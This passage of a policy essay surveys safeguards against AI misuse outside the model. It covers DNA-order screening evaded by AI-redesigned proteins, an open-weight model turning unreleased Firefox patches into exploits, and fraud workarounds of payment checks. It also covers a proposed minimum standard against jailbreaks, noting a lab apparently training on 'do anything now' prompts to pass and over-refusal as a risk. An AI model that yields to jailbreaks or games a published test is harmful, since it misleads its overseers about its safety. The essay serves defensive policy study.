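### Screening orders for DNA

Making a virus from its genetic sequence requires DNA, and laboratories usually order it from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. They can refuse an order even if a model has taught the customer a lot about virology.

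Nucleic acid screening has a weakness that resembles one in AI safeguards. Screening software mostly looks for similarity to known sequences, but AI protein design tools can change a sequence substantially while, by the tools' own predictions, preserving what the protein does. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source tools to design tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins, and four screening programs did not reliably detect them.

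Before publishing, Wittmann and colleagues worked with the makers of the screening software on repairs. The repaired programs caught on average about 97% of the altered versions judged most likely to work. The researchers never made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the altered versions, including the roughly 3% that the programs missed, would have been harmful.

This episode is more encouraging than most jailbreak cases. Nobody could withdraw the design tools, since anyone can run them, but the suppliers could update their own software. Defenders keep control of a check outside the model even after the model's weights become public.

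Attackers can try to avoid DNA screening by finding a supplier that doesn't screen orders, splitting an order among several companies or making the DNA themselves. Each requires more skill or contacts than rewording a prompt, and governments can make evasion harder by requiring every supplier to screen and helping suppliers share warnings. Legitimate virologists face delays and questions about their work as a result. Screening also doesn't prevent attacks with chemical weapons, or with pathogens taken from nature or stolen from a laboratory.

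### Repairing software faster

An attack that relies on a software flaw fails once the flaw is fixed, whichever model found it. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in the autumn's AI-assisted attacks was new. Ordinary updates and basic precautions would therefore probably have stopped many of the attacks, including those by attackers with unrestricted models.

AI can speed up the repairs. In an exercise described in *When AI leaves the lab*, British officials used AI models for a month to look for weaknesses at nine government organisations. One flaw would have let an outsider start an automated process in the code behind an important digital service by posting a specially written comment. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. The models' output cost £13,000, or about £1,400 per organisation, excluding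 the time staff spent checking the findings and making repairs.

Large software suppliers are finding many more flaws than before. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech in which Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that some suppliers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update. He also said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

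Attackers can also use any repair to find out where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 analysed repairs to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. It identified the flaws they fixed and built working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, so a criminal might consider such an attack worth the money.

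Finding flaws quickly is therefore of limited use unless repairs also reach users quickly. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advised organisations on 1 December 2026 to expose less to the internet and install repairs within hours. This is hard for a hospital that has to test each update before installing it on its equipment. An attacker who finds no usable flaw can also steal a password or trick an employee, as intruders did long before AI.

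### Controlling payments

Payment controls are suited to fighting fraud for the same reason they hurt spam sellers, who depended on card payments from customers. A scammer can use any model to write a message, but the victim's money still has to reach an account the scammer can draw on. A bank can delay an unusual transfer, warn the customer or close the receiving account without knowing whether the scammer used a model.

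Fraudsters get round these checks by coaching victims on what to tell the bank, paying other people for the use of their accounts, or asking for gift cards or cryptocurrency. These methods reduce the profit, since some victims become suspicious and helpers want a share. Ransomware gangs already take cryptocurrency, so authorities have a better chance of stopping them when they exchange it for ordinary money. A gang can respond by looking for an exchange that doesn't check who its customers are or where their money came from.

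Payment controls are useless against spies and anyone who wants to hurt people rather than rob them. They also inconvenience honest customers when a bank delays their transfers or mistakenly closes their accounts, much as false positives inconvenience AI users.

### A minimum standard for every company

These outside defences don't protect against every misuse, so there is still a case for making the weaker models harder to exploit. Timm and colleagues propose a Minimal Standard under which no known or easily found version of the jailbreaks in their collection should reliably produce usable help with hacking or weapons that could cause mass casualties. They recommend layered defences like those some companies already use, including monitoring the model's reasoning.

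Two of the four companies already resist these attacks, so the standard is achievable, though their safeguards took more than a year to develop. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require this standard when they buy AI systems. A common minimum would also help the more careful companies, which otherwise risk losing customers to competitors that block less.

No such minimum was in general use in 2026. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management measures remained voluntary. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them between models.

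A standard that measures only resistance to attack could seriously harm honest users. Companies could pass by refusing far too much, and if every company did so, people whose work the safeguards block would have no other model to use. Limiting false positives and giving verified professionals access would help. Publishing a set of attacks also gives companies a reason to train their models on those attacks alone, as OpenAI seems to have done with the "do anything now" prompts. FAR.AI plans to revise its collection, which would make such training less useful for passing.

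Open-weight models are harder to include because their developers lose control of the safeguards on release. The main decision is whether to publish the weights at all. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of release, in which developers share a model more widely only when they have credible evidence that they can control its risks. They note that without common rules, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

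Restricting open models has drawbacks. AISI values these models because users can run them privately, adapt them and rely on them not to change, and because some safety research requires access to the weights. Licence terms are a weak substitute for restriction. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were put to Chinese military use despite terms that forbade it. National rules also have limited reach. A standard that only American and European developers adopted would not cover GLM, Kimi or DeepSeek, which all come from Chinese companies.

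A shared minimum is therefore most useful for dangerous tasks that only a few closed models can do. Few companies would have to agree, and an attacker would have no open-weight model to switch to. It would do very little against ordinary phishing emails, because free models already write them well. Regulators would have to keep reviewing which tasks only a few closed models can do. If the gap in hacking ability stays at about half a year, a free model may be able to do by July what only the best closed models can do in January.
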